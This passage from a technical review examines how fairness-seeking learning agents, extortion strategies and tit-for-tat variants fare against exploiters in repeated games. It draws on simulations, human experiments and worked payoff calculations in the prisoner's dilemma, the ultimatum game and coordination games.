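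These populations contained only two rules, and neither was the coercive rule described earlier, which earned twice as much as a selfish learner. McAvoy and colleagues don't report any games between that rule and the fair learner. Their results show that fair learning can replace selfish learning, but a population of fair learners could still be invaded by a rule designed to exploit them.

### Partners who leave early

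The fair learner reaches equal payoffs with a selfish partner only in the long run. Its fairness objective depends only on what the current strategies earn. The learner doesn't track past losses or try to recover them, so a partner that leaves early keeps what it gained at the learner's expense.

Players in the model also revise their strategies only between repeated games, which last 1,000 rounds on average. A fair learner with a random starting strategy cooperates with a constant defector in half of all rounds on average, so during the first game the defector earns 1 per round and the learner loses 0.5. If the partner always cooperated instead, the learner would still cooperate half the time on average, and the partner would earn 0. A partner that plans to play only one game has a strong incentive to exploit the learner.

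The learner cooperates less with a partner that stays longer, but each of its probabilities of cooperating can fall by at most 0.1 per accepted change. A learner that starts by cooperating after half of its partner's defections needs at least five such changes to bring that probability close to zero, whereas tit-for-tat retaliates in the next round.

### A partner that never changes

The only fixed opponents in the simulations are computer programs from an experiment with human players, and the supporting information adds no adversary that plans against the rule. The fair learner came to cooperate fully with a generous program but not with an extortionate one. McAvoy and colleagues didn't report a match against a constant defector, so the estimates that follow are rough calculations from the published rule's formula for ω, not results from the paper.

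Suppose the fair learner cooperates with a constant defector in a share q of rounds. It loses q per round, the defector gains 2q, and the gap is 3q. Efficiency favors raising q, because the joint payoff is also q. Fairness favors lowering it. The two pressures balance when ω is 1/2:

$$3q = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2} \approx 1.18\,\sigma$$

With σ = 0.1, this gives q of about 4%. The learner's revisions are large compared with that, so its strategy would jump around the balance point, and its average could be nearer 5%. The defector then gains about 0.08 to 0.10 per round for as long as the match lasts, and the learner loses half as much.

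This loss is permanent, both in absolute terms and relative to the defector. It is much smaller than the 1/3 per round that generous tit-for-tat loses when it forgives a third of defections, but plain tit-for-tat stops losing after one round. The fair learner can't stop its loss because it keeps testing whether cooperation will raise the joint payoff, and against a constant defector, cooperation always does. A defector that cares about its own payoff has no incentive to keep defecting, since it could earn 1 by cooperating. An adversary that only wants to do harm gives up about 0.9 per round to lower the learner's payoff by slightly more than 1, close to the one-for-one rate it would face against tit-for-tat.

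### A partner that defects a little

A more patient adversary could aim for the largest payoff gap the learner will tolerate. Suppose it cooperates most of the time but defects at random in a share d of rounds, whatever the learner does. If the learner matched these defections one for one, payoffs would be equal and the adversary would earn 1 − d, slightly less than from full cooperation. But when payoffs are equal, the learner tries to raise the joint payoff, which it can do by forgiving the defections. It therefore becomes more lenient until the gap is large enough for fairness to outweigh the gain in joint payoff.

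If the learner ends up forgiving everything, the adversary earns 1 + d, the learner earns 1 − 2d, and the gap is 3d. The pressures balance at the same gap as before, so with σ = 0.1 the adversary can defect in about 4% of rounds. It would then earn 1.04 and the learner 0.92.

This estimate assumes that the learner revises its strategy in very small steps. With steps of up to 0.1, it would often punish the adversary more than necessary, which could cancel a gain of 0.04. The margin is wider for a more tolerant learner. McAvoy and colleagues say that σ = 0.25 gives qualitatively similar results across their main examples, and at that value an adversary could defect in about 10% of rounds.

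| Partner | σ | Fair learner's payoff | Partner's payoff | Relative loss | Absolute loss | Incentive to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.08 | yes | yes | no |
| Always defects | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.20 | yes | yes | no |
| Defects in 4% of rounds | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.04 | yes | no | yes, if steps are small |
| Defects in 10% of rounds | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.10 | yes | no | yes, if steps are small |

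A selfish learner is unlikely to find this approach because it compares payoffs against the fair learner's current strategy. While that strategy punishes defection, each extra defection lowers the selfish learner's payoff. The gain comes only after the fair learner has become more lenient, so the partner has to anticipate how its own play will change the fair learner.

Lowering σ would shrink both kinds of loss, but σ can't go to zero, because a learner with no tolerance considers only fairness and stays stuck in mutual defection. McAvoy and colleagues chose σ for each game by trying 100 values between 0.01 and 1 against a selfish learner and, in most cases, keeping the one that earned the fair learner the most. A value chosen this way may make the learner too tolerant with a partner that never learns or one that plans ahead.

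### Fairness rewards in the ultimatum game

Later work studied a similar trade-off in the ultimatum game. Its learners use Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and updates the table after every round.

Some fair behavior appears even without a preference for fairness. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learners take turns as proposer and responder, with payoff as their only goal. Proposers could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the total, and responders set the minimum they would accept at one of the same three values. Learners that gave weight to both past experience and future rewards mostly settled on the even split, and otherwise on 0.3. A responder that was getting 0.3 would sometimes demand 0.5. The even split lasted if the proposer then raised its offer; otherwise, the responder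 went back to accepting 0.3.

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, kept the three offers but fixed the roles. They gave each learner a second table for a fairness reward, earned whenever both players received the same amount. Each learner chose its actions by a weighted average of the two tables. With a fairness reward of 0.2 and a fairness weight of 0.2, the pair mostly split evenly but sometimes settled on 0.3. At a weight of 0.5, the proposer always offered half except when exploring at random, but the responder set its minimum at 0.3 more often than not. At 0.8, the responder again demanded half most of the time.

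The responder was most tolerant of low offers at a moderate fairness weight, and the size of the rewards suggests why. If the proposer offers 0.3 by chance, accepting gives the responder a payoff of 0.3 and no fairness reward. Refusing leaves both players with 0, which counts as equal and earns the fairness reward of 0.2. With a fairness weight of w, accepting is worth 0.3(1 − w) and refusing is worth 0.2w, so refusing is better only when w is above 0.6. This rough calculation ignores later rounds, but it fits the change that Zhang and colleagues found between weights of 0.5 and 0.8. At a weight of 0.2, the responder probably demanded half because holding out could bring it better offers later, as it did for learners with no fairness reward.

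When fairness had all the weight, responders chose the three minimums about equally often, including 0.8, which made them refuse an even split. A refusal was rewarded as a fair outcome, so both players earning nothing scored as well as both earning half. McAvoy and colleagues found the same weakness in a learner that values only fairness.

The main simulations make it hard to tell whether a proposer could exploit the tolerant responder, because the proposer had the same fairness reward, which kept it from lowering its offer even though the responder would have taken less. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the proposer cared only about its payoff. The pair settled on 0.3 when the responder's fairness reward and weight were low, and on the even split when they were high enough. A selfish proposer can therefore exploit a responder whose preference for fairness is weak.

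That version also hid the responder's last minimum from the proposer, which saw only its own last offer. Without any fairness reward, this change was enough to eliminate the even splits that had been common before, so the low splits may be due as much to the proposer's limited information as to its selfishness.

A responder that accepts 0.3 while the proposer keeps 0.7 suffers a relative loss. The proposer has an incentive to exploit this responder, since an even split gives the proposer only 0.5. The responder suffers no absolute loss, because 0.3 is the most it can guarantee itself when the proposer may offer that little.

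In the rough calculation above, at a weight of 0.5, accepting a low offer is worth more than refusing it, however often low offers arrive. A proposer could therefore start with occasional low offers and make them routine, unless the responder learned that refusing brought better offers later. The responder couldn't learn this if the proposer never raised its offer. A responder with a weight above 0.6 would keep refusing, but against such a proposer it would earn 0 in every round instead of the 0.3 it could get by accepting.

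## Extortion of adaptive players, and refusal to yield

A proposer in the ultimatum game states its demand openly, but a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can make the same kind of demand through its responses to its partner's moves. The player rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile for the partner and keeps most of the gain. In 2012, Press and Dyson showed that a strategy with one round of memory can do this whatever the partner's strategy.

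### How one player fixes the ratio of the payoffs

Press and Dyson called their strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in the proof that equals zero. Suppose player X cooperates with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$ after the four possible outcomes, in the order used earlier. X picks three numbers A, B and C and sets its probabilities so that

$$\begin{aligned} p_1 - 1 &= AR + BR + C \\ p_2 - 1 &= AS + BT + C \\ p_3 &= AT + BS + C \\ p_4 &= AP + BP + C \end{aligned}$$

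The right side of each line is A times X's payoff in that outcome, plus B times Y's payoff, plus C. The left side is the change in X's chance of cooperating from that round to the next. Over a long game these changes average to zero, because X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The right sides must also average to zero, so the long-run payoffs satisfy $A\pi_X + B\pi_Y + C = 0$. Y can influence how often each outcome occurs, but it can't make the long-run payoffs violate this equation.

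An extortioner chooses $C = -P(A+B)$. As Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set out, the line then becomes

$$\pi_X - P = \chi\,(\pi_Y - P), \qquad \chi = -\frac{B}{A}$$

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With a factor of 3, X's surplus over mutual defection is always three times Y's. The choice of C also makes $p_4$ zero, so an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection.

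In the donation game, a player can extort by responding only to its partner's last move. If it never cooperates after a defection and cooperates with probability p after cooperation, a formula from Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, gives the factor as

$$\chi = \frac{2-p}{2p-1}$$

A probability of p = 5/7 gives a factor of 3. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 2 with probability 5/7, for an average net gain of 3/7. The extortioner receives 2 and gives up an average of 5/7 in return, for a net gain of 9/7. If the partner always cooperates, these are the two players' average earnings per round. At p = 1 the strategy is tit-for-tat and the factor is 1. As p falls towards 1/2, the factor grows without limit and the partner's gain from cooperating approaches zero.

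A partner who yields to this extortioner earns 3/7, which is a relative loss but not an absolute one, because its security value is 0. The extortioner has an incentive to exploit the partner because it earns 9/7, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. The selfish learner described earlier was in the same position as this partner when the coercive rule extorted it with a factor of 2.

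### Why a selfish learner yields and an envious one may not

A partner that cooperates in a share y of rounds earns 3y/7. This payoff rises with y, so a selfish learner moves steadily towards full cooperation, and the extortioner doesn't need to change its strategy.

The gap between the players' payoffs also rises, to 6y/7. An inequity-averse partner that applies its preferences to long-run payoffs values cooperation at (3/7)(1 − 2α)y, where α measures its envy. If α is above 1/2, cooperating makes the partner worse off by its own standard, so it refuses. More generally, it refuses any extortion factor above 1 + 1/α.

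For α = 0.6, the limit is a factor of 2.67, which leaves the partner with 27% of the total surplus. The same agent accepts exactly this share as its minimum in the ultimatum game, so extortion is in effect an ultimatum spread over many rounds. An extortioner who knows the partner's α can demand slightly less than the limit and earn about 1.26 per round, while the envious partner earns about 0.47.

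The fairness-mediated learner tolerates much less extortion. By the same rough calculation as in the previous section, with σ = 0.1, an extortioner benefits only up to an extortion factor of about 1.13.

### How people respond to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people yield to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students at two German universities each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. They didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents, and mutual defection paid each 10 cents. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator got nothing.

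Hilbe and colleagues used four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The strong extortioner had a factor of 3 and the mild one a factor of 1.5. Whenever cooperation broke down, the generous programs fell further below the mutual cooperation payoff than the student did, by a factor of 3 for the strong program and 1.5 for the mild one. Sixteen students faced each strong program and 14 faced each mild one. Against all four, a student earned the most by cooperating in every round.

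Both extortioners earned more than the students they played, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs did (19.2 and 20.8 cents per round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7). The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

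Hilbe and colleagues estimate that a student who resisted the strong extortioner by cooperating 10% less often lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. The program's loss was about 2.6 times the student's, close to the ratio typically used in experiments that let people pay to punish others.

McAvoy and colleagues re-analyzed the two strong treatments to ask whether selfish learning could explain the results. In both, students cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, cooperation had risen to 85.4% against the generous program but only to 33.3% against the extortioner. A simulated selfish learner came to cooperate equally with both programs, whereas a simulated fairness-mediated learner cooperated fully only with the generous one. In the mild treatments, where a student could cooperate fully without falling as far behind, the difference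 in students' cooperation was smaller and not statistically significant.

Weaker incentives don't explain the refusals. The programs' published probabilities imply that switching from constant defection to constant cooperation would have raised a student's pay by about 9 cents per round against the strong extortioner and about 8 cents against the strong generous program. But the students may not have been comparing total payoffs. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it defected. Since an extortioner defects more often, people who return their partner's last move will cooperate with it less, even if they don't notice they are behind. The experiment can't fully separate this habit from a dislike of unequal pay, though more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

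### When people know they face a program

McAvoy and colleagues add that the difference disappears when people know their opponent is a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment behind that claim, which found that this knowledge alone did not remove the difference. In the experiment, 256 students played the same two strong programs, with variations in the number of rounds and in whether the students knew what they were playing against.

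| Students knew it was a program | Rounds | Program that earned more | Students cooperated more with the generous program |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 60 | generous | yes |
| no | 500 | generous, by a wider margin | yes |
| yes | 60 | about equal | yes |
| yes | 500 | extortionate | no clear difference |

In the last condition, students cooperated in 68% of rounds with the extortioner and 65% with the generous program. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. On the usual scale, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round, the extortioner averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. Over the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

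There are two possible reasons why people resisted extortion less when they knew their opponent was a machine. They may not care about falling behind a machine, since nobody receives its winnings. They may also refuse an extortioner in the hope of changing its behavior, and see no point in trying this with a program. In either case, their resistance depended on what they believed about the opponent. An artificial agent that insists on fairness only with partners it believes are responsive would have a similar weakness, because an extortioner could gain by appearing unable to change.

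### When being ahead pays

Refusal works by making extortion unprofitable, so it should work less well when the extortioner gains something from being ahead. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested this with pairs of people who played 49 rounds. One treatment had no bonus. In another, one randomly chosen player in each pair could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner. In the third, either player could win it. Players in the no-bonus treatment earned about €11 on average, so the bonus was worth nearly as much as the whole game.

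Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without a bonus and 35% with one. Of the 18 players who were the only ones eligible for the bonus, ten won it. Partners sometimes defected in protest, which reduced the earnings of the players whom Becks and Milinski classified as extortioners. But the extortioners did not respond by cooperating more, and their partners largely gave in. The extortioners ended up with more than the players who behaved generously in the no-bonus treatment, but only because of the bonus.

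The classification of strategies is a weak point, because Becks and Milinski had to infer them from each pair's payoffs and then analyzed the pairs that fitted the pattern. The drop in cooperation is firmer evidence, since it covers all players.

Unequal power has a similar effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* let some players replace their partners, and classified 13 of 29 such players as extortioners. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per round and their partners earned 16.1, while players with the same power who didn't extort earned 22.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) also found that people try to extort one another. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.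 In the other games, the attempts destroyed cooperation.

### Strategies that make extortion backfire

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed rules that have the same effect as the students' own decisions to refuse cooperation. They called these rules unbending strategies. They assume that the extortioner wants the highest payoff for itself and can adjust its strategy to get it.

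An unbending strategy is a fixed memory-one strategy that meets two conditions against every extortioner. First, neither player's payoff may depend on the overall size of A, B and C, so the extortioner can't gain by adjusting it. Halving all three leaves the extortion factor unchanged but makes the extortioner more likely to repeat its own last move. In the donation game with a factor of 3, for example, halving changes the extortioner's strategy from (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0) to (6/7, 1/2, 5/14, 0). Second, the extortioner's payoff must fall whenever it raises its factor. Its best choice is then to lower the factor to 1, which turns its strategy into tit-for-tat.

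Chen and Fu found four classes of strategy that meet the first condition, and worked out which members also meet the second. Class A strategies always cooperate after mutual cooperation and never cooperate after defecting on a cooperator. One example for the donation game, (1, 1/2, 0, 1/8), cooperates half the time after a partner defects on it, and one time in eight after mutual defection.

Suppose the defender meets the extortioner with factor 3. The extortioner defects after two in seven of the defender's cooperative moves, and the defender responds by defecting half the time. Once both have defected, the extortioner is never the first to cooperate again, and the defender takes eight rounds on average to do so. Both players therefore defect in 61% of rounds, and the defender cooperates in only 34%. The extortioner still gets three times as much as the defender, but its payoff is only 0.44,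 compared with the defender's 0.15.

Class D contains every zero-determinant strategy that is more generous than an extortioner. In the donation game, this includes generous tit-for-tat as long as it forgives fewer than half of defections, the same limit that removes a partner's incentive to exploit it. The generous tit-for-tat from the first section forgives a third, so it is unbending. It confines the two players' payoffs to a line on which the partner's payoff falls below the mutual-cooperation level by a quarter as much as the agent's does. The match's payoffs are where this line crosses the extortioner's. When the extortioner raises its extortion factor, its line tilts and the crossing point moves down the agent's line, so both players earn less.

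The table gives the extortioner's payoff per round in the donation game, calculated from these strategies. The partner's payoff is the extortioner's payoff divided by the extortion factor.

| Extortion factor | Partner always cooperates | Generous tit-for-tat (x = 1/3) | Class A defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
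| 10 | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Both defenders remove the incentive to extort, but only generous tit-for-tat is fair in the sense used here. The class A defender never yields when it is ahead, so if it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs, as CAPRI does.

Its probabilities are close to those of PSO Gambler, a strategy that was not designed to resist extortion. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies to score well against more than 170 opponents. PSO Gambler was one of these, trained with particle swarm optimization, and its probabilities are roughly (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). Chen and Fu found that it is unbending in the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

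Extortioners do even worse in games where one-sided cooperation gives the two players a lower combined payoff than mutual defection. If T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, an extortioner with factor 2 loses 0.45 per round against win-stay lose-shift, and its partner loses 0.23. The extortioner's payoff is still twice its partner's, but because both are negative, the extortioner loses more. In these games, an extortioner is therefore not guaranteed to earn at least as much as its partner.

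### The golden ratio

An extortioner that stops demanding more than its share could still stop cooperating altogether. Chen and Fu therefore considered a selfish partner that may use any strategy based on the defender's last move. Against a class A defender, this partner gets its highest payoff either by always returning cooperation or by never cooperating. Always returning cooperation is better against every class A defender if the benefit of cooperating is at least $(1+\sqrt{5})/2$ times the cost (the golden ratio, about 1.62).

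Below that ratio, some class A defenders are too lenient after mutual defection. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner only 1.2. The strategy (1, 0.6, 0, 0.1) is then unbending, since every extortioner earns less against it than the 0.20 it would get from fair play. But constant defection earns 0.24, because the defender sometimes cooperates again after mutual defection. The defender loses 0.20 per round, even though it is unbending.

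In the standard donation game the ratio is 2, so mutual cooperation is always the best result available to the partner, but a selfish learner might not reach it. Suppose the defender plays (1, 1/2, 0, 1/8) and the learner never cooperates after the defender defects. The learner then gains from cooperating more only if it already returns more than a third of the defender's cooperative moves. Below a third, each small increase lowers its payoff, so it learns to always defect, earning 0.4 per round while the defender loses 0.2. Every extortioner starts above this threshold, because its probability of returning cooperation is over 1/2, but a partner that begins by always defecting starts below it. Other class A defenders avoid this problem by cooperating less often after mutual defection. Class D defenders don't have it, because the learner's payoff rises with its cooperation from any starting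 point.

### Unbending strategies in a population

Extortioners also do badly when more successful strategies spread, partly because two extortioners earn nothing from each other. In Chen and Fu's simulations of 100 players who could all meet one another, extortioners almost vanished under strong selection, while PSO Gambler, generous strategies and tit-for-tat were all more common than average.

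Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, placed players on a grid where each interacted with four neighbors. When a player died, its neighbors competed to fill the space, with a slight advantage for those with higher payoffs. With only extortioners and unconditional cooperators present, extortioners with a high enough extortion factor made up half the population in the long run. Adding PSO Gambler kept extortioners below a third of the population, however high their factor. PSO Gambler was then the most common strategy, followed by unconditional cooperation.

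The formulas behind this result assume very weak selection and rare mutations. With three strategies, chance alone would give each a third of the population, so the result shows which strategies do better than chance but gives little indication of how much better. The model also included no constant defectors. They could have exploited both the unconditional cooperators and PSO Gambler, which cooperates after some defections.

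### Who adapts, and who doesn't

Chen and Fu's main result requires an extortioner who adapts and a defender who does not, while Press and Dyson's requires the reverse. In both cases, the fixed player determines the outcome, and the other player accommodates it by following its own payoff.

A defender who refuses to yield earns less than it would by yielding until the extortioner gives in. Against an extortion factor of 3, the class A defender earns 0.15 per round by refusing and generous tit-for-tat earns 0.27, compared with 0.43 for yielding. Once the extortioner becomes fair, either defender earns 1 per round. If that change came all at once, the class A defender would earn more overall by refusing as long as extortion lasted less than about two thirds of the game. For generous tit-for-tat, the limit would be nearly four fifths. If the extortioner never changes, refusing lowers the defender's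 earnings in every round, and the only benefit is that the extortioner earns less than it would have by being fair.

Knight and colleagues entered 204 strategies, including three extortioners, in a tournament where neither side adapted its rule. The extortioners won about 85% of their matches but finished 200th, 201st and 202nd by total score, because they spent about two thirds of their rounds in mutual defection. Tit-for-tat won no matches and came 69th. The memory-one PSO Gambler came fourth.

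The highest-scoring strategies sometimes behaved like extortioners. They cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. An extortioner that remembers only one round can't do this because it treats everyone alike. A partner may therefore cooperate with everyone else and still exploit a fair agent that yields.

An adversary that knows its opponents' rules may do better with a strategy that is not strictly extortionate. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, drew 1,000 random pairs of memory-one opponents and searched for the memory-one strategy that earned the most against each pair. In many cases, that strategy was not close to extortionate. A fair agent therefore needs more than resistance to extortion against an informed opponent.

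When both players adapt, the outcome depends on how fast each one learns. Chen and Fu modelled this with a parameter that divides the speed of learning between the two, ranging from a fixed defender to a fixed extortioner. Between these extremes, the players are in an arms race, where adjusting quickly raises a player's payoff now but can give the other player more influence later. Chen and Fu report that defenders who learn quickly can still bring about fairness and cooperation, as long as they remain unbending to some degree. This condition matters because a defender that follows only its own payoff has no reason to stay unbending while the extortioner holds firm, since yielding gives it a higher payoff in the meantime.

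An agent with a preference for fairness can keep learning without being drawn into full cooperation by a rise in its own payoff, because its refusal comes from its objective rather than from a fixed strategy. But it still yields to any demand within its tolerance for inequality.

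## Retaliation when the two sides disagree about what is fair

In the donation game, every move is plainly either cooperation or defection. In most settings, an agent sees only ordinary actions, such as a step to the left or a price offer, and must work out whether its partner is defecting before it can retaliate. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) adapted tit-for-tat to such settings and called the result approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

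### Estimating what the partner gained

The agent first trains by playing both sides of the game. It uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. It develops two policies, or rules for choosing an action in each situation. The cooperative policy maximizes the players' combined reward, and the punishing policy is what two selfish players learn. The agent then meets its partner and follows this procedure:

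1. Play the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's actions, estimate how much more the partner stands to earn from it than from the cooperative action. Add the difference to a running total, the debit.
3. Once the debit passes a threshold, T, play the punishing policy for long enough to cost the partner α times the debit, where α is greater than 1.
4. Reset the debit to zero and cooperate again.

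In the donation game, a partner that defects on a cooperator earns 2 instead of 1, so each defection adds 1 to the debit. Suppose T is 3 and α is 1.5. The agent doesn't punish the first three defections. The fourth raises the debit to 4, so the punishment must reduce the partner's earnings by 6. This takes six rounds, because the partner earns 0 instead of 1 while both defect, and the partner ends up 2 points worse off than if it had always cooperated. It does better to defect three times and then stop. It then gains 3 points and the agent loses 6, compared with full cooperation. This hardly changes the averages over a long game, but over ten rounds the partner would average 1.3 points per round and the agent 0.4.

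If the agent's estimates were exact, it could set T to zero and leave no room for unpunished defections. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, without noise and under certain conditions on the game, the partner then does best by cooperating. But a neural network's estimates contain errors, which add up. If the errors average zero, an honest partner's debit still drifts up and down and eventually passes any fixed threshold, after a typical time that grows roughly with the square of T. Doubling T therefore makes false accusations about four times rarer, but it also doubles the amount a careful cheat can take.

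Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, a game where two players move around a grid and pick up coins of two colors. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's color. They report that the agent cooperates with copies of itself, resists exploitation by defectors and gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

The agent can still lose to an opponent that always defects. In each ten-round cycle of the donation game example, the defector would earn 2 in each of four rounds and nothing in the six rounds of punishment, averaging 0.8 per round while the agent averaged −0.4. The agent would never recover its losses, relative or absolute, but the defector would have no incentive to exploit it, since the defector could earn 1 per round by cooperating.

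### A partner that runs the same test

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, built an exploiter that, unlike a constant defector, tries to stay below the threshold for punishment. Its opponent is learning tit-for-tat, a fair agent that keeps learning during the game and runs a statistical test on its partner's actions. The fair agent punishes its partner when a model of a learner that maximizes the combined reward fits those actions much worse than an unrestricted model does. The exploiter runs a copy of this test on its own behavior and defects whenever it predicts that the test will not detect the defection.

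The table shows average payoffs over 4,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. An agent using a strict test accuses its opponent on weaker evidence than an agent using a lenient one. The exploiter expects a lenient test in both matches.

| Agent's test | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Honest, lenient test | −1.11 | −1.11 |
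| Lenient | Exploiter | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| Strict | Honest, strict test | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Strict | Exploiter | −0.91 | −1.81 |

The strict test catches the exploiter, but two honest agents that use it punish each other by mistake. Clifton and Riché calculated the equilibrium of a game in which one designer picks a test and the other picks an honest agent or an exploiter. At equilibrium, the first designer picks the lenient test 88% of the time and the strict one otherwise, and the second picks the exploiter 12% of the time. The fair agent then averages −1.23 and its partner −1.08. These differences are small, with standard errors of up to 0.1. In longer games, the fair agent and the exploiter settled into mutual cooperation at every setting Clifton and Riché tried.

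### Two reasonable standards

A test for defection presumes that both sides agree on what cooperation is. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that an outcome one agent considers fair can look like exploitation to the other, even when both know all the payoffs. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem with a simple coordination game. Two players each choose B or S:

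| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both choose B, they earn the highest total. If both choose S, the player who earns less gets as much as possible. They could also toss a coin each round to decide between B and S, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. This maximizes the product of their payoffs, a standard from the mathematician John Nash. Neither player is tempted to defect, because nobody gains from a mismatch, but they can still earn nothing if each follows a different standard.

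Stastny and colleagues define a norm as the behavior expected of each player, a test for departures from that behavior, and a punishment for those departures. A norm-adaptive policy can follow more than one norm and chooses among them based on what has happened in the game so far. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is not norm-adaptive, because its designer gives it only one norm.

They trained agents on the repeated version of this game, the prisoner's dilemma, Coins and a variant of Coins. In the variant, the players have to pick up some coins together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Other coins are for one player alone. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total, but under a standard that also counts inequality, the disadvantaged player may take a coin alone now and then.

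Agents that trained separately still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and in Coins. In the two games with competing standards of fairness, separately trained pairs did slightly worse than jointly trained pairs when both agents had the same standard, and much worse when they didn't. Agents trained with LOLA, a method that accounts for how the partner will learn, also failed in the coordination game, because separate training runs had settled on different outcomes.

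Approximate Markov tit-for-tat failed in two ways. In the coordination game, a partner that insisted on S gained nothing from the mismatch, so the debit never rose and the agent kept choosing B. In the Coins variant, the agent registered a gain when its partner followed a different standard of fairness, and it punished the partner as a defector.

Stastny and colleagues then gave the agent a set of acceptable standards. This agent checks whether its partner is following a different standard before it punishes. If so, it draws a new standard at random from its set. It punishes only behavior that it classifies as defection. In the coordination game, two such agents failed to cooperate only when their sets had no standard in common. The table gives cross-play scores for the Coins variant. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards.

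| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts highest total only | Player 2 accepts less inequality only | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making just one player flexible repaired most of the damage. The disagreement did serious harm in only one of the two role assignments. In the other, each player may have held the standard that favored its partner, which would give them little reason to retaliate.

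### Flexible or firm

A flexible agent gives its partner a reason not to be flexible. Suppose two designers prepare agents for the coordination game. Each can build a firm agent, which accepts only the standard that favors its owner, or a flexible one, which accepts either. When a flexible agent meets a firm one, it redraws its standard until the two match, and it then stays at the outcome its partner prefers. Two flexible agents settle on B or S equally often. Leaving out the few mismatches at the start, the payoffs per round are:

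| | Player 2 firm on S | Player 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 firm on B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Being firm raises player 1's payoff from 3 to 4 and player 2's from 1.5 to 2 if the partner is flexible, but lowers player 1's from 2 to 0 and player 2's from 1 to 0 if the partner is also firm. Each designer therefore wants to use a bully strategy, which means committing to being firm and convincing the other designer of this early enough for them to give way.

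If neither designer knows what the other will choose, there is an equilibrium in which each builds a firm agent one time in three. Two firm agents then meet in one match out of nine. On average player 1 earns 2.67 and player 2 earns 1.33, a ninth less than two flexible agents would earn.

The tests of exploitation don't establish which agent has wronged the other. A flexible player 2 that meets a firm player 1 earns 1 while its partner earns 4, which is a relative loss. A flexible player 1 that meets a firm player 2 earns 2, the same as its partner, so a rule that checks only the payoff gap would not flag this case. Neither flexible player suffers an absolute loss, because each earns more than it could guarantee itself by randomizing, which is 4/3 per round for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. Two firm agents both suffer an absolute loss because they earn 0.

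Whether player 2 had an incentive to exploit player 1 depends on which outcome counts as fair. By holding firm, player 2 earns 2, which is more than the 1.5 it would get from a coin toss but the same as it would get from an equal split. If the equal split is fair, player 2 did not exploit player 1.

### Whether the tradeoff is fundamental

Stastny and colleagues argue that no agent can both resist exploitation and cooperate with partners who hold other standards of fairness. In their proof, an agent is unexploitable if its strategy is part of an equilibrium, meaning that the partner it was built for can't gain by playing differently.

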